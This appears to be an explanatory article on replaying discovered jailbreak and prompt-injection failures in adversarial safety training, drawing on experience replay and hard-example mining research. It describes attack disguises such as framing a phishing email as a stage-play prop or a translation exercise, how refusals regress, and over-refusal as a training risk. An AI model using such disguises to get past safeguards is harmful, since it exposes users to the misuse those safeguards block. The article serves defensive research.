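# Replaying discovered failures in the adversarial safety training of language models

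## What is a buffer of discovered failures, and why keep one?

Adversarial safety training is a method for making a language model harder to misuse. Developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, train the model to handle them, and then search again. Many of these inputs are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers from a model that normally refuses to give them. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent will read and obey them. The method is in commercial use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training the company's browser agent against an automated attacker, prioritizing the attacks that the agent currently fails to resist.

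Some training loops also keep the inputs that made the model fail. A failure buffer stores these inputs so that later training can reuse them. Other names for it are replay pool, experience pool and archive. The practice comes from experience replay, which reinforcement learning researchers have used since the early 1990s.

### The training loop

An attacker writes a prompt, and the defender, the model being trained, answers it. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the defender's weights to make safe answers to such prompts more likely. This loop runs many times, and many systems also train the attacker, rewarding it for each unsafe answer it provokes.

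The attacker may be a person, a fixed program or a trained model. It usually starts with a plainly stated harmful goal, such as getting instructions for identity theft, and disguises it. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a single model play both attacker and defender. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a separate attacker against a population of defenders. Their attacker can test drafts on a defender before submitting a final attack, and it gets no reward for an attack that breaks the scenario's rules, such as one that edits a file no outsider could reach.

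The judge's scoring rule determines what counts as a failure, so two teams with the same attacks and the same defender could end up with different buffers. Wang and colleagues' judge gives each answer a score from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, instead ask three yes-or-no questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, use a judge with a middle label, "controversial", which they treat as unsafe.

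Two common ways to update the defender are supervised training on refusals and reinforcement learning. In supervised training, developers pair each attack prompt with a target answer, typically a refusal or a safe alternative, and adjust the weights to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the defender writes its own answers, the judge's score serves as a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Wallace and colleagues note that supervised training requires fully labelled demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning can start from the malicious prompts alone.

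Many recent systems use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The defender writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO scores each one against the others. In the version that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) use in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the score, or advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

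Suppose the defender writes eight answers to a prompt, six safe (reward 1) and two unsafe (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each unsafe one about −1.73. If all eight answers are safe, or all eight are unsafe, their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt on that step.

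### What the buffer holds

A buffer can store a harmful goal, an attack prompt, a prompt with a target answer, or a full record of what the model once answered. These differ in how much of the failure they specify.

If only a goal is stored, the attacker has to invent a new disguise each time the goal comes up, whereas a stored attack prompt already includes the disguise. Wang and colleagues keep both, in a pool with one half for the attacker and one for the defender. A goal goes into the attacker's half when the attacker fails to break the defender, and an attack prompt goes into the defender's half when the attack succeeds. A prompt stored with a target answer suits supervised training, because the update needs a target. The target describes how the model should behave, so it stays usable as the model changes, as long as developers still want that behaviour.

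A recorded answer is different, because it shows only how a particular model behaved at a particular moment. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, give an example of how quickly such a record can become outdated. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. After 200 further training steps on ordinary instruction-following examples, none of which concerned bank robbery, it began its answer to the same request with advice on planning the heist. The prompt was still as good a test as before, but the recorded refusal no longer described how the model responded.

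This is why an old prompt can easily go back into training. The current model answers it again, the judge scores the new answers, and the update is based on the model's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning researchers call this on-policy training, where the "policy" is the model that chooses the answers. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) store only prompts, in their case mathematics problems, for this reason. The drawback is that writing new answers takes more computing time than any other part of GRPO training.

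Reusing the old answers saves that time and makes the training off-policy. GRPO tolerates a little of this. A typical setting makes about four updates on each batch of answers before collecting new ones, according to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026). Using older answers requires storing more data. In *Headroom-Drift Replay*, Park and Chang (2026) store with each group of answers its original advantages and the probability that the generating model gave to every token (a word or piece of a word). The update then weights each token by the ratio of its probability now to its probability then. If the model once gave a token a probability of 0.5 and now gives it 0.05, the ratio is 0.1. Before reusing a group, their method also averages the squared change in log-probability across it and skips the group if the average exceeds a set limit. Even a correctly weighted old answer may add little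 to training, because once the current model almost never writes a given harmful reply, lowering its probability further has almost no effect.

### From admission to removal

Whether a case enters the buffer depends on its score. Wang and colleagues add an attack prompt when the defender's reward for its answer falls below a set level. Baroian and Berger add a problem when the model solves between a quarter and three quarters of its attempts, which excludes problems it always fails. The first buffer is meant to collect weaknesses, while the second is meant to collect cases that are currently useful for GRPO training.

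The buffer stores each case with a score and usually a count of how often the case has come up. The loop uses these to compute a priority, a number that sets how often it replays the case. Most designs then mix replayed cases with new ones in each training batch. Baroian and Berger also impose a waiting period before a prompt can return, set to ten training steps in their main experiments.

Stored scores become outdated because each update changes the defender. The gap between a stored score and the score the current model would get on the same case is called staleness. Replay is a good time to update the score, because the model has to answer the prompt anyway. Wang and colleagues overwrite the old reward with the new one.

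Deciding when to remove a case is hard because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. A loop that re-tests each case once and discards it if the answer is safe has a 70% chance of discarding an attack that still works three times in ten. Sampling eight answers is a better test, though an attack that works one time in ten still has a 43% chance of drawing eight safe answers in a row. Wang and colleagues evict a case once its new score clears the threshold. Yu and colleagues wait for repeated evidence, so that one chance refusal cannot remove a dangerous prompt. Baroian and Berger measure the model's success rate again after each reuse and put the problem back only if the rate is still between a quarter and three quarters, up to a limit of fifteen reuses. Park and Chang's buffer drops its oldest entries when it is full, whether or not the model has solved them.

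### One attack over three rounds

An invented example shows the difference a buffer can make. In round one, the attacker finds that the defender will write a convincing phishing email if the request presents it as a prop letter for a stage play. Six of the defender's eight answers are unsafe. The defender trains on this prompt and others like it, and by the end of the round all eight of its answers are safe.

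In round two the stage-play disguise no longer works, so training shifts the attacker towards another, in which the phishing email is presented as a translation exercise. The defender then trains on translation prompts. Suppose that this training weakens the first repair, so that the stage-play prompt would now succeed four times in eight. Without a buffer, that prompt never comes up again and the relapse goes unnoticed. In round three the attacker moves on to a third disguise. The training log records only the success of current attacks, so it shows no sign of the relapse, and the defender finishes training with a vulnerability that its developers believe they fixed.

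With a buffer, the loop stores the stage-play prompt in round one and mixes it into the batches of round two. Partway through round two, the defender gives two unsafe answers out of eight. GRPO can then compare safe and unsafe answers, and the update counters the relapse while the translation training is still under way. In round three, all eight answers are safe, so the replay uses eight answers' worth of compute and produces no learning signal. The loop must then either drop the prompt, which leaves the repair unchecked from round four onwards, or keep spending compute to check it.

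### Why failures are worth keeping

One argument for a buffer is that failures are scarce. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post on the same attacker that Wallace and colleagues describe, reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model fails on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections. A loop that discards each failure after one use gets very little training from a search of that size. Finding failures by hand takes even more effort. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on an automated testing system at Anthropic, testers in one bounty programme spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking a filter for dangerous biology questions. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more.

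This argument is somewhat weaker when failures take fewer requests to find, because storing each one then saves less work. In the same report's test for leaks of a model's private reasoning, the automated system needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak, while human experts needed roughly 102,200.

When real failures are rare, the judge's false alarms also make up a larger share of the buffer. If five of 10,000 attacks succeed and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred, about 100 false alarms would enter the buffer alongside the five real failures. Most of the replayed prompts would then be ones the defender had already handled well. At low failure rates, a second check before adding a prompt to the buffer is probably worthwhile.

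The other argument is that later training may undo a fix. Cao and colleagues trained eight chat models further on harmless data, such as general instructions, code and mathematics problems, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) both treat this kind of loss as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. But Cao and colleagues found that a simple classifier, fitted to the original model's internal activity and then frozen, could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 versions. The models had kept the distinction but acted on it less reliably. If adversarial training does similar damage, replay may have less to restore than if the distinction itself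 had been lost.

These experiments show that refusals are fragile, but not how often one round of attack training undoes another. Their training data contained no safety examples, whereas every round of an adversarial loop trains the defender to resist some attack.

### Four risks

Forgetting, in the context of these loops, is a rise in the success of earlier attacks after the defender has trained on later ones. The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks for which the judge finds the answer unsafe. Yu and colleagues offer a formal version. They take the attacks that worked at an earlier step *t*₀ and average the change in each one's success rate between then and a later step *t*:

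F(*t*₀, *t*) = average of [ASR at *t* − ASR at *t*₀].

Forgetting has occurred when F exceeds a small positive tolerance. This test is lenient because F is measured from the attacks' success rate before the defender trained on them. The stage-play prompt's success rate fell from 75% to zero and, without a buffer, rose back to 50%. Its F is therefore −25 points, which doesn't count as forgetting even though the prompt works half the time again. Measured from the lowest rate after that training, the rise would be 50 points.

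The search for new failures can also stall when the attacker narrows to a few kinds of attack that already succeed. This is called attacker collapse, and it fills the buffer with near-copies. Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, twelve kinds of harm by ten styles of disguise, and use normalized entropy to measure how evenly the attacker covers the grid. The score is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 when every attack falls in one cell. An attacker that divides its attempts equally among four cells scores about 0.29. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, its attacks drifted towards a few stock themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever goal it started from. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO tends to reduce the variety of attacks even when the defender trains as well.

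A defender may overfit to the buffer, learning the stored prompts without learning to resist attacks in general. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to build an attacker, because models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in small fixed collections and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. Replay increases the risk by showing the model the same prompts repeatedly. The attack success rate on the buffer can fall even when the defender is overfitting, so developers need held-out attacks that they use only for testing, preferably including whole kinds of attack the defender has never seen.

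Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. If every prompt in training is an attack, a defender that refuses everything earns a perfect score, and a buffer of successful jailbreaks adds more attacks. Liu and colleagues therefore have their attacker disguise harmless requests too, and the defender loses reward when it refuses one. Supervised training can also cause over-refusal. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, adding too many safety examples to the training data led models to reject harmless queries.

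## What does prioritized experience replay show about repeating surprising cases?

Experience replay trains a reinforcement learning agent on the same experience more than once. The agent stores its experience in a buffer as transitions, each of which records the situation it was in, the action it took, the reward it received and the situation that followed. It then trains on random samples from the buffer, rather than learning from each transition once and discarding it. DQN, the DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games, kept its last million transitions and trained on each about eight times. Replay steadies training because neighbouring moments in a game look alike, and random sampling breaks up these runs of similar data. It also gives rare events more than one chance to influence the agent.

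DQN gave every stored transition the same chance of being replayed. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) replays surprising transitions more often. Most later schemes for replaying hard cases borrow from it, including the priorities in some failure buffers.

### Measuring surprise

DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it can compare that estimate with a slightly better-informed one. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

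δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose the agent values an action at 5, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a situation where it values the best action at 8. With γ = 0.99 the error is 1 + 7.92 − 5 = 3.92. The action turned out much better than expected, so training raises its estimate of 5.

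Schaul and colleagues used an artificial task to show how much the order of replay can matter. The agent must make a sequence of correct moves, any wrong move ends the attempt, and only the last correct move earns a reward. With 16 situations, the buffer holds 131,070 transitions, only one of which carries a reward. An agent learned exponentially faster when an oracle always picked the most useful transition to replay than when transitions were replayed at random. No real system has such an oracle, but replaying the transition with the largest TD error also substantially reduced the number of updates needed.

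### The sampling rule and its correction

Always choosing the largest error makes training narrow, so Schaul and colleagues made the choice random but uneven. Transition *i* has a priority pᵢ and comes up with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α.

The exponent α sets how strongly sampling favors high-priority transitions. At α = 0 every transition has an equal chance, and at α = 1 the chances are proportional to the priorities. In the proportional variant, the priority is the absolute TD error plus a small constant, so that no transition's chance falls to zero. In the rank-based variant, the priority is 1 divided by the transition's position in a list sorted by error, which limits the influence of extreme values. If one of three transitions has an error that grows from 4 to 400 while the other errors stay at 1, its chance at α = 1 rises from 67% to over 99% under the proportional rule but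 stays at 55% under the rank-based rule. New transitions enter with the highest priority in the buffer, which makes an early first replay likely.

Uneven sampling changes what the agent learns, because frequent cases pull harder on the network. To compensate, the method multiplies each update by an importance weight,

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of stored transitions. Take three transitions with errors 4, 1 and 1, set α = β = 1, and ignore the small constant:

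| Absolute error | Chance of selection | Weight | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 2 | 1/3 |

The last column shows why full correction restores the uniform objective. If gᵢ is the update from transition *i*, the average weighted update is Σ P(i) · gᵢ / (N · P(i)), which simplifies to (1/N) Σ gᵢ, the same average as under uniform sampling. The remaining benefit is that the agent learns from the surprising transition in many small steps rather than the few large ones it would take under uniform sampling. Large steps can disrupt a neural network. In practice, Schaul and colleagues also divided all the weights by the largest one, which shrinks the steps without changing their average direction, and they raised β gradually to 1 during training.

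Without the weights, the first transition counts four times as much as either of the others. A safety-training loop that replays hard attacks more often and leaves out the correction therefore minimizes a weighted average of the loss over its buffer, favouring the hard attacks, rather than the plain average. Developers may well want that, since a single reliable jailbreak can do more damage than many weak ones. But α then determines how much each failure counts in training, as well as how fast the model learns.

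### The Atari results

Schaul and colleagues changed how two existing agents sampled from the replay buffer, but kept their network, million-transition buffer and evaluation. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value, because high-error transitions produce larger updates. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, and each test game began from a position taken from human play.

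Adding rank-based priorities to DQN raised the median score over 49 games from 48% to 106% and improved results in 41 of them. The gain was smaller on Double DQN, a stronger agent that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values. Its median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128% with proportional priorities and to 113% with rank-based ones. Learning was about twice as fast, and the proportional version matched the ordinary agent's best median performance after 38% of the training time.

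The well-known figure of 41 games out of 49 comes from an early version that had no importance weights and instead reduced α to zero during training, so it is not evidence that correcting with importance weights helps. Each game's score also comes from a single training run, so the results for individual games are less certain than the overall pattern.

The same researchers also ran a small test outside games that is closer to the problem of rare attacks. They removed 99% of the images of the digits 0 to 4 from the training data in a standard set of handwritten digits, then trained a classifier with uncorrected priorities. It made fewer errors than a classifier trained with uniform sampling and came close to one whose training loss weighted the rare digits 100 times as heavily. If one kind of jailbreak is rare in the buffer but still succeeds, error-based sampling should replay it more often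 without anyone having to label it.

The paper also warns of three weaknesses. Random rewards can keep an error high even when there is nothing left to learn, a problem that noisy labels and unsolvable cases also cause in supervised training. Errors shrink slowly in a neural network, so a few transitions can dominate replay and the agent can overfit to them. The method also updates a transition's score only when it replays that transition, so the buffer may drop one with a low first score before it is replayed again. Random sampling eases the last two problems without removing them. Schaul and colleagues suggested a "staleness bonus" that would raise a transition's priority the longer it went without replay.

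### Why the gain comes early

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, showed that uncorrected prioritized sampling makes each case's average contribution to the gradient grow with the square of its error, as it would under uniform sampling with a cubic loss. In ordinary regression the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is already proportional to the error, and sampling in proportion to the error multiplies by the error again. In the example above, the large error contributes four times as much as a small one under uniform sampling and sixteen times as much under uncorrected prioritized sampling.

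They then proved that a cubic loss reduces large errors faster than a squared loss. In their example, 1,000 cases each start with an error of 2. With equal learning rates, the cubic loss is ahead until each error has fallen to about 0.57. It then falls behind because its gradient is proportional to the squared error, and squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller. Solving their equations shows that reaching an error of 0.1 takes 9.5 units of time with the cubic loss and 3.0 with the squared loss.

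The proof explains only part of the benefit of prioritized sampling. If all 1,000 errors are equal, prioritized sampling is the same as uniform sampling, so the speed-up in that illustration comes entirely from the larger steps taken with the cubic loss. The benefit of sampling itself depends on how uneven the errors are. Suppose each update removes a tenth of the selected case's error. With errors of 4, 1 and 1, prioritized sampling removes an average of 0.3 per update, compared with 0.2 for uniform sampling. Once the large error has fallen to 1, the two methods remove the same amount. By both arguments, the gain should be largest early in training.

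Even that gain requires accurate scores for all the cases, and Pan and colleagues identified two reasons a real buffer doesn't have them. Most of its priorities are stale, and its coverage is poor because it contains only what the agent has already encountered.

To test the first problem, they trained small networks to fit a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side and slowly on the other. One version recomputed every priority after every update, while another updated only the priorities of the cases it had just used, as standard prioritized replay does. The version with full recomputation learned clearly faster, and the one with outdated priorities did worse than uniform sampling. Full recomputation also did better on Mountain Car, a simple control task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. To test the second problem, they cut the curve-fitting data to 400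 examples. The advantage of prioritized over uniform sampling shrank sharply, even when all priorities were up to date.

Their remedy was to generate new situations. Starting from a known state, the method moves step by step towards states where the estimated error is high, using a model of the environment to predict the results of actions there. It outperformed standard prioritized replay on four small control tasks, although in the main comparisons it had a perfect model of the environment. The equivalent in safety training would be to search for new attacks near the defender's weak points, which is a task for the attacker rather than the replay buffer.

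### When uniform sampling does as well

Later tests have been less favourable to prioritization. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, compared several versions of prioritized replay in a corridor of 50 positions with a reward only at the far end. Prioritization should do well here, because value estimates have to be updated backwards from the reward, one position at a time. It sped up learning when the agent only had to predict the value of each position under a fixed way of moving and stored each value in a separate table entry. When the agent also had to choose its own moves, no version was more efficient than uniform replay. The same was true on four standard control tasks, with 100 runs per method.

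They traced part of the trouble to the way neural networks generalize. The simplest prioritized version replayed the rewarded step so often that the network overestimated the value of nearby positions too. Those estimates were used to compute the targets for other positions, so the error spread along the corridor. Training too often on one jailbreak could similarly change a defender's answers to other prompts, though a safety loop that trains towards fixed refusals lacks this feedback because its targets don't depend on the model's own estimates.

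Panahi and colleagues also disagree with Pan and colleagues about the effect of outdated priorities. They found that recomputing all the priorities every ten steps gave no benefit with neural networks, even on Mountain Car, where Pan and colleagues had seen a clear one. Pan and colleagues deliberately used a very small network, in which each update disturbs the values of many other situations, whereas Panahi and colleagues used a larger one. Outdated priorities may therefore matter most when training on one case strongly affects the others. Neither experiment shows how far that holds for a large language model.

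The benefit of prioritization can also come from the change in objective alone. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) showed that any uneven sampling scheme has the same average update as uniform sampling with a different loss. For a squared-error loss with prioritized replay, the equivalent loss raises the error to the power 2 + α − αβ. This power is 3 when α = 1 and there is no correction (β = 0), which gives Pan and colleagues' cubic loss, and 2 with full correction (β = 1), which gives the ordinary squared loss.

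Fujimoto and colleagues tested this equivalence with two agents. One sampled by priority, with a loss chosen to remove the bias towards outliers, and the other sampled uniformly, with a loss that produced the same average update. On simulated robots the two performed alike, and both did much better than the standard agent on the hardest task, making a humanoid walk. Ordinary prioritized replay lowered the standard agent's score on that task from 6,438 to 5,629. On ten Atari games, however, the prioritized agent did better on average than the uniform one, which they attributed to long games with rare rewards. Researchers who credit a failure buffer with an improvement should therefore include a control that gives hard attacks more weight without replaying them more often.

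*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) also found that prioritization did little for agents in thirty 3D games. Plain replay helped them, and the best mixture was seven replayed samples for every new one. Performance dropped sharply when batches contained no new experience.

### Replay in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models still relies mainly on fresh answers from the current model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, says this is probably because the vast number of possible outputs, rare rewards and long tasks make old data hard to use. But generating answers takes a lot of compute, and recent work tries to learn more from each one. Most of this work concerns mathematics, where a program can check the result.

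Some methods store only the problem and not the model's answers, so they have no old data to correct. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) gives each problem the priority p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of the model's answers that are correct. The formula follows from GRPO, because if an answer's advantage is its reward (1 or 0) minus the group average *p*, the average squared advantage in the group is p(1 − p). A problem solved in four of eight attempts scores 0.25, one solved in two or six scores about 0.19, and one always or never solved scores zero.

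Fatemi tested the method on 1,000 mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. Over 250 training steps, the method was almost always ahead of random selection on two benchmarks. Fatemi describes the experiment as a proof of concept. Prioritizing enlarges the average update, and both runs used the same learning rate, so part of the difference may come from larger updates.

When this formula is applied to safety training, a jailbreak that works every time has a safe-answer rate of zero and therefore a priority of zero. TD-error priorities would place it near the top, but GRPO places it at the bottom because there is no safe answer to reinforce. Fatemi's loop sets aside problems that the model always or never solves and retests a few every ten steps. Retesting detects when a problem the model never solved has become learnable, but it doesn't teach the model to solve it. For a jailbreak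 that always works, a loop could instead use supervised training on a written refusal.

Other methods store answers. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) keep individual answers, both right and wrong, and prioritize those with the largest absolute advantage. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. The buffer therefore favours rare successes on hard problems and rare mistakes on easy ones. Yoo and colleagues report that another method, RLEP, replays only verified correct answers. According to *TrajEvolve* (2026), recent methods typically set priorities by correctness or by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was.

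Yoo and colleagues point out that GRPO breaks two assumptions behind the Atari method. Refreshing an old answer's advantage takes much more compute, because the advantage depends on the whole group and the model would have to write a new group of answers. Language models also change quickly, so answers become outdated within a few updates. Their method deletes answers older than ten training steps, keeps every fresh answer in the batch, and adds half as many replayed ones. The update limits a replayed answer's influence once its probability has changed, but does not fully correct for the answer's age. They deliberately omit the importance weights, because full correction would cancel the buffer's intended preference for high-advantage answers.

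They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The gains over GRPO without replay were 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 percentage points. At 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 29.4%, but results varied by about two points between the three training runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Simpler replay gave no consistent benefit and did worse than no replay at 4 billion parameters. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

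Their tests of individual design choices, each based on one run, suggest that how old data is handled matters at least as much as how priorities are chosen. Raising the age limit from ten steps to sixty cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%, slightly below the 15.8% it reached without replay. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 26.7% without replay, but only 23.5% when the whole batch was drawn from a mixed pool of new and old answers, which allowed old answers to crowd out new ones. Prioritizing by advantage added only 0.4 points over replaying the same number of answers at random.

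Park and Chang store whole groups of answers in a buffer and skip groups whose probabilities have shifted too far. They rank the rest by "headroom", the average room left to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. A word with a probability of 0.9 has headroom of 0.1 in a good answer and 0.9 in a bad one. In tests where a model searches for information over several steps, their method scored 0.358 on average, barely above the 0.355 for simple replay. The gain was clearer over training without replay on 50% more fresh answers, which scored 0.321 and took 197 seconds per step instead of 166. Replay therefore seems most useful where new experience is slow to collect. This may include attacks on AI agents that browse the web or use tools, since each attempt can take many steps.

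Even with this filter, most stored groups were never replayed, and a small set accounted for most of the reuse. In a failure buffer, the same pattern would leave many old attacks untested.

### What carries over to an adversary that changes

The problem with scores that change only on replay also applies to safety training, where it is more serious. In Atari the rules of the game stay fixed, so a low error often means the agent has learned the transition. In safety training a low score means the defender resisted the attack when last tested, and later training may have undone that. A loop guided only by priority would rarely re-test the stage-play jailbreak once the defender had learned to refuse it. The loop therefore has to choose some replays without using the scores, as in Fatemi's periodic retests.

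Poor coverage is also a bigger problem against an adversary than in Atari, where an agent misses situations because it hasn't reached them yet. An attacker looks for the situations that training missed, and recomputing every score in the buffer cannot reveal an attack that nobody has found.

The results on three-dimensional games and on mathematics also suggest that every batch should include new experience. In a safety loop, that means new attacks as well as new answers, because even newly written answers to old jailbreaks don't measure how the defender handles new ones.

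The ten-step age limit suits recorded answers but not attack prompts, because it could delete a first-round jailbreak before the second round ended. Schaul and colleagues advised that a system that erases memories should keep enough old experience to prevent cycles. They compared this to the "hall of fame" in research on competing agents, which keeps past opponents available for training. An attacker would create such a cycle by returning to an abandoned disguise once the defender had forgotten it.

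There is little reason to expect the doubled learning speed on Atari to carry over. Part of that gain came from passing information about rare rewards back through long sequences of moves, and a single-prompt jailbreak has no such sequence. The mathematics results are more comparable, but they show gains of a point or two at best. They also measure how well a model learns from a fixed set of problems, not whether it keeps an old skill while an opponent changes what it trains on.

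The importance weights are also less justified for a failure buffer. Full correction gives stored cases the same average influence they would have under uniform sampling. An Atari agent's buffer roughly reflects the situations it has recently met, but a failure buffer reflects whatever the attacker happened to produce. If 900 of 1,000 stored jailbreaks are versions of the same translation trick, the corrected objective gives that trick 90% of the weight, regardless of how often real users would try it.

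## When does concentrating on the hardest cases make training worse?

Hard-example mining is the counterpart of prioritized replay in supervised learning, where each training example has a label meant to give the correct answer. It spends most of the training updates on the examples the model currently gets most wrong. This works well in object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in a picture, but it can seriously harm training when some examples are hard only because their labels are wrong.

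### Why hard examples help in object detection

An object detector examines many regions of each image, and nearly all of them contain only background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports that older detectors could face 100,000 background examples for every object, and that later ones, which examine only promising regions, still face about 70. A model soon learns to recognize sky and grass, after which most of its training examples teach it very little.

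In the 1990s, researchers dealt with this with bootstrapping, a method that closely resembles a failure buffer. They trained a detector on a small set of examples, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the training set and trained it again. This is slow with a deep neural network, because training has to pause during each search for false alarms.

Shrivastava and colleagues searched for hard examples during every update. Their method takes two images, which contain about 4,000 candidate regions, and computes each region's loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. It drops any region that largely overlaps one with a higher loss, so that a single difficult spot cannot fill the batch, and then trains on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. A failure buffer full of reworded copies of one jailbreak needs a similar filter.

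On a standard test, the method raised mean average precision, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, from 67.2 to 69.9. On COCO, a larger and harder set of images, the equivalent score rose from 19.7 to 22.6. When the researchers instead trained on 2,048 regions at a time, easy and hard alike, with a higher learning rate, the score on the first test reached 68.7. Concentrating on hard regions therefore accounts for roughly 1.2 of the 2.7 points gained on that test. It also raised the time per update from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds.

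Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept every region but changed how much each one counts. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label, the usual loss is −log *p*. Focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p.

At γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and γ = 2 worked best in the paper's tests. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 background regions and 0.1 on a single object. Under the ordinary loss, the background regions contribute 105 in total and the object contributes 2.3, so the background dominates the update. With γ = 2, the background contributes 1.05 and the object 1.87.

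This change raised average precision on COCO from 31.1 to 34.0. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0, while the best version of online hard example mining that Lin and colleagues tried scored 32.8. Hard example mining discards easy examples, whereas focal loss only reduces their weight. Too much emphasis on hard examples also lowered precision, which fell to 32.2 at γ = 5.

A defender that refuses nearly every attack is similar to these detectors, because it has nothing left to learn from most attacks. But the detectors also had mostly reliable labels. Lin and colleagues note that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors in case they are outliers.

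### What happens when labels are wrong

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, corrupted part of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. They tested Selective Backprop, which ranks each example's loss against recent losses and is more likely to train on examples with higher ranks. In its stricter setting, an example at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance of being selected, compared with 1% at the 10th percentile. On average, the method trains on a third of examples in this setting.

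On clean data, the method reached the target accuracy after training on a third as many examples as standard training, and its best error rate was 4.39%, close to the standard 4.28%. When the researchers gave a quarter of the images random labels, its error rose to 12.28%, compared with 8.53% for standard training. With random labels on half the images, its error was 33.73%, against 13.27% for standard training. A milder setting that kept half the examples had a much lower error, 14.66%.

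The method chose corrupted examples more often than clean ones. An unusual photograph of a frog and a frog labelled "truck" both have a high loss, but only the photograph helps the model recognize frogs. A second method, which uses prioritized sampling only when it is predicted to help, performed similarly to standard training on the corrupted data but saved little or no work.

Hu and colleagues also tried ranking examples by how uncertain the model was about them, without using the labels. When half the labels were random, this version reached the target accuracy with half as many examples as standard training. It did worse than ranking by loss when the corrupted images were random noise, because a model can be uncertain about an image that contains nothing to learn.

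Much less corruption can still cause trouble. Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning*, changed 10% of the labels in three image datasets at random. The examples with the highest loss were then overwhelmingly mislabelled. If a method trains on the hardest tenth of its candidates and a tenth of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples alone can fill every batch once the model has learned the rest.

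### Reducible loss

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022), the full version of that work, prioritizes examples by how much training on them would improve the model elsewhere, rather than by how wrong the model is on them. It measures this improvement using data that the main model does not train on.

Let D be the data the model has already learned from, H the held-out data, and (x, y) a candidate example with input *x* and label *y*. The best candidate is the one that makes the held-out labels most probable after the model has trained on it. Training a separate copy of the model on every candidate would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives another way to write the same quantity:

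log p(H | D, x, y) = log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D) + log p(H | D).

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Since loss is −log p, the best candidate is the one with the largest value of

loss of a model trained on D − loss of a model trained on D and H.
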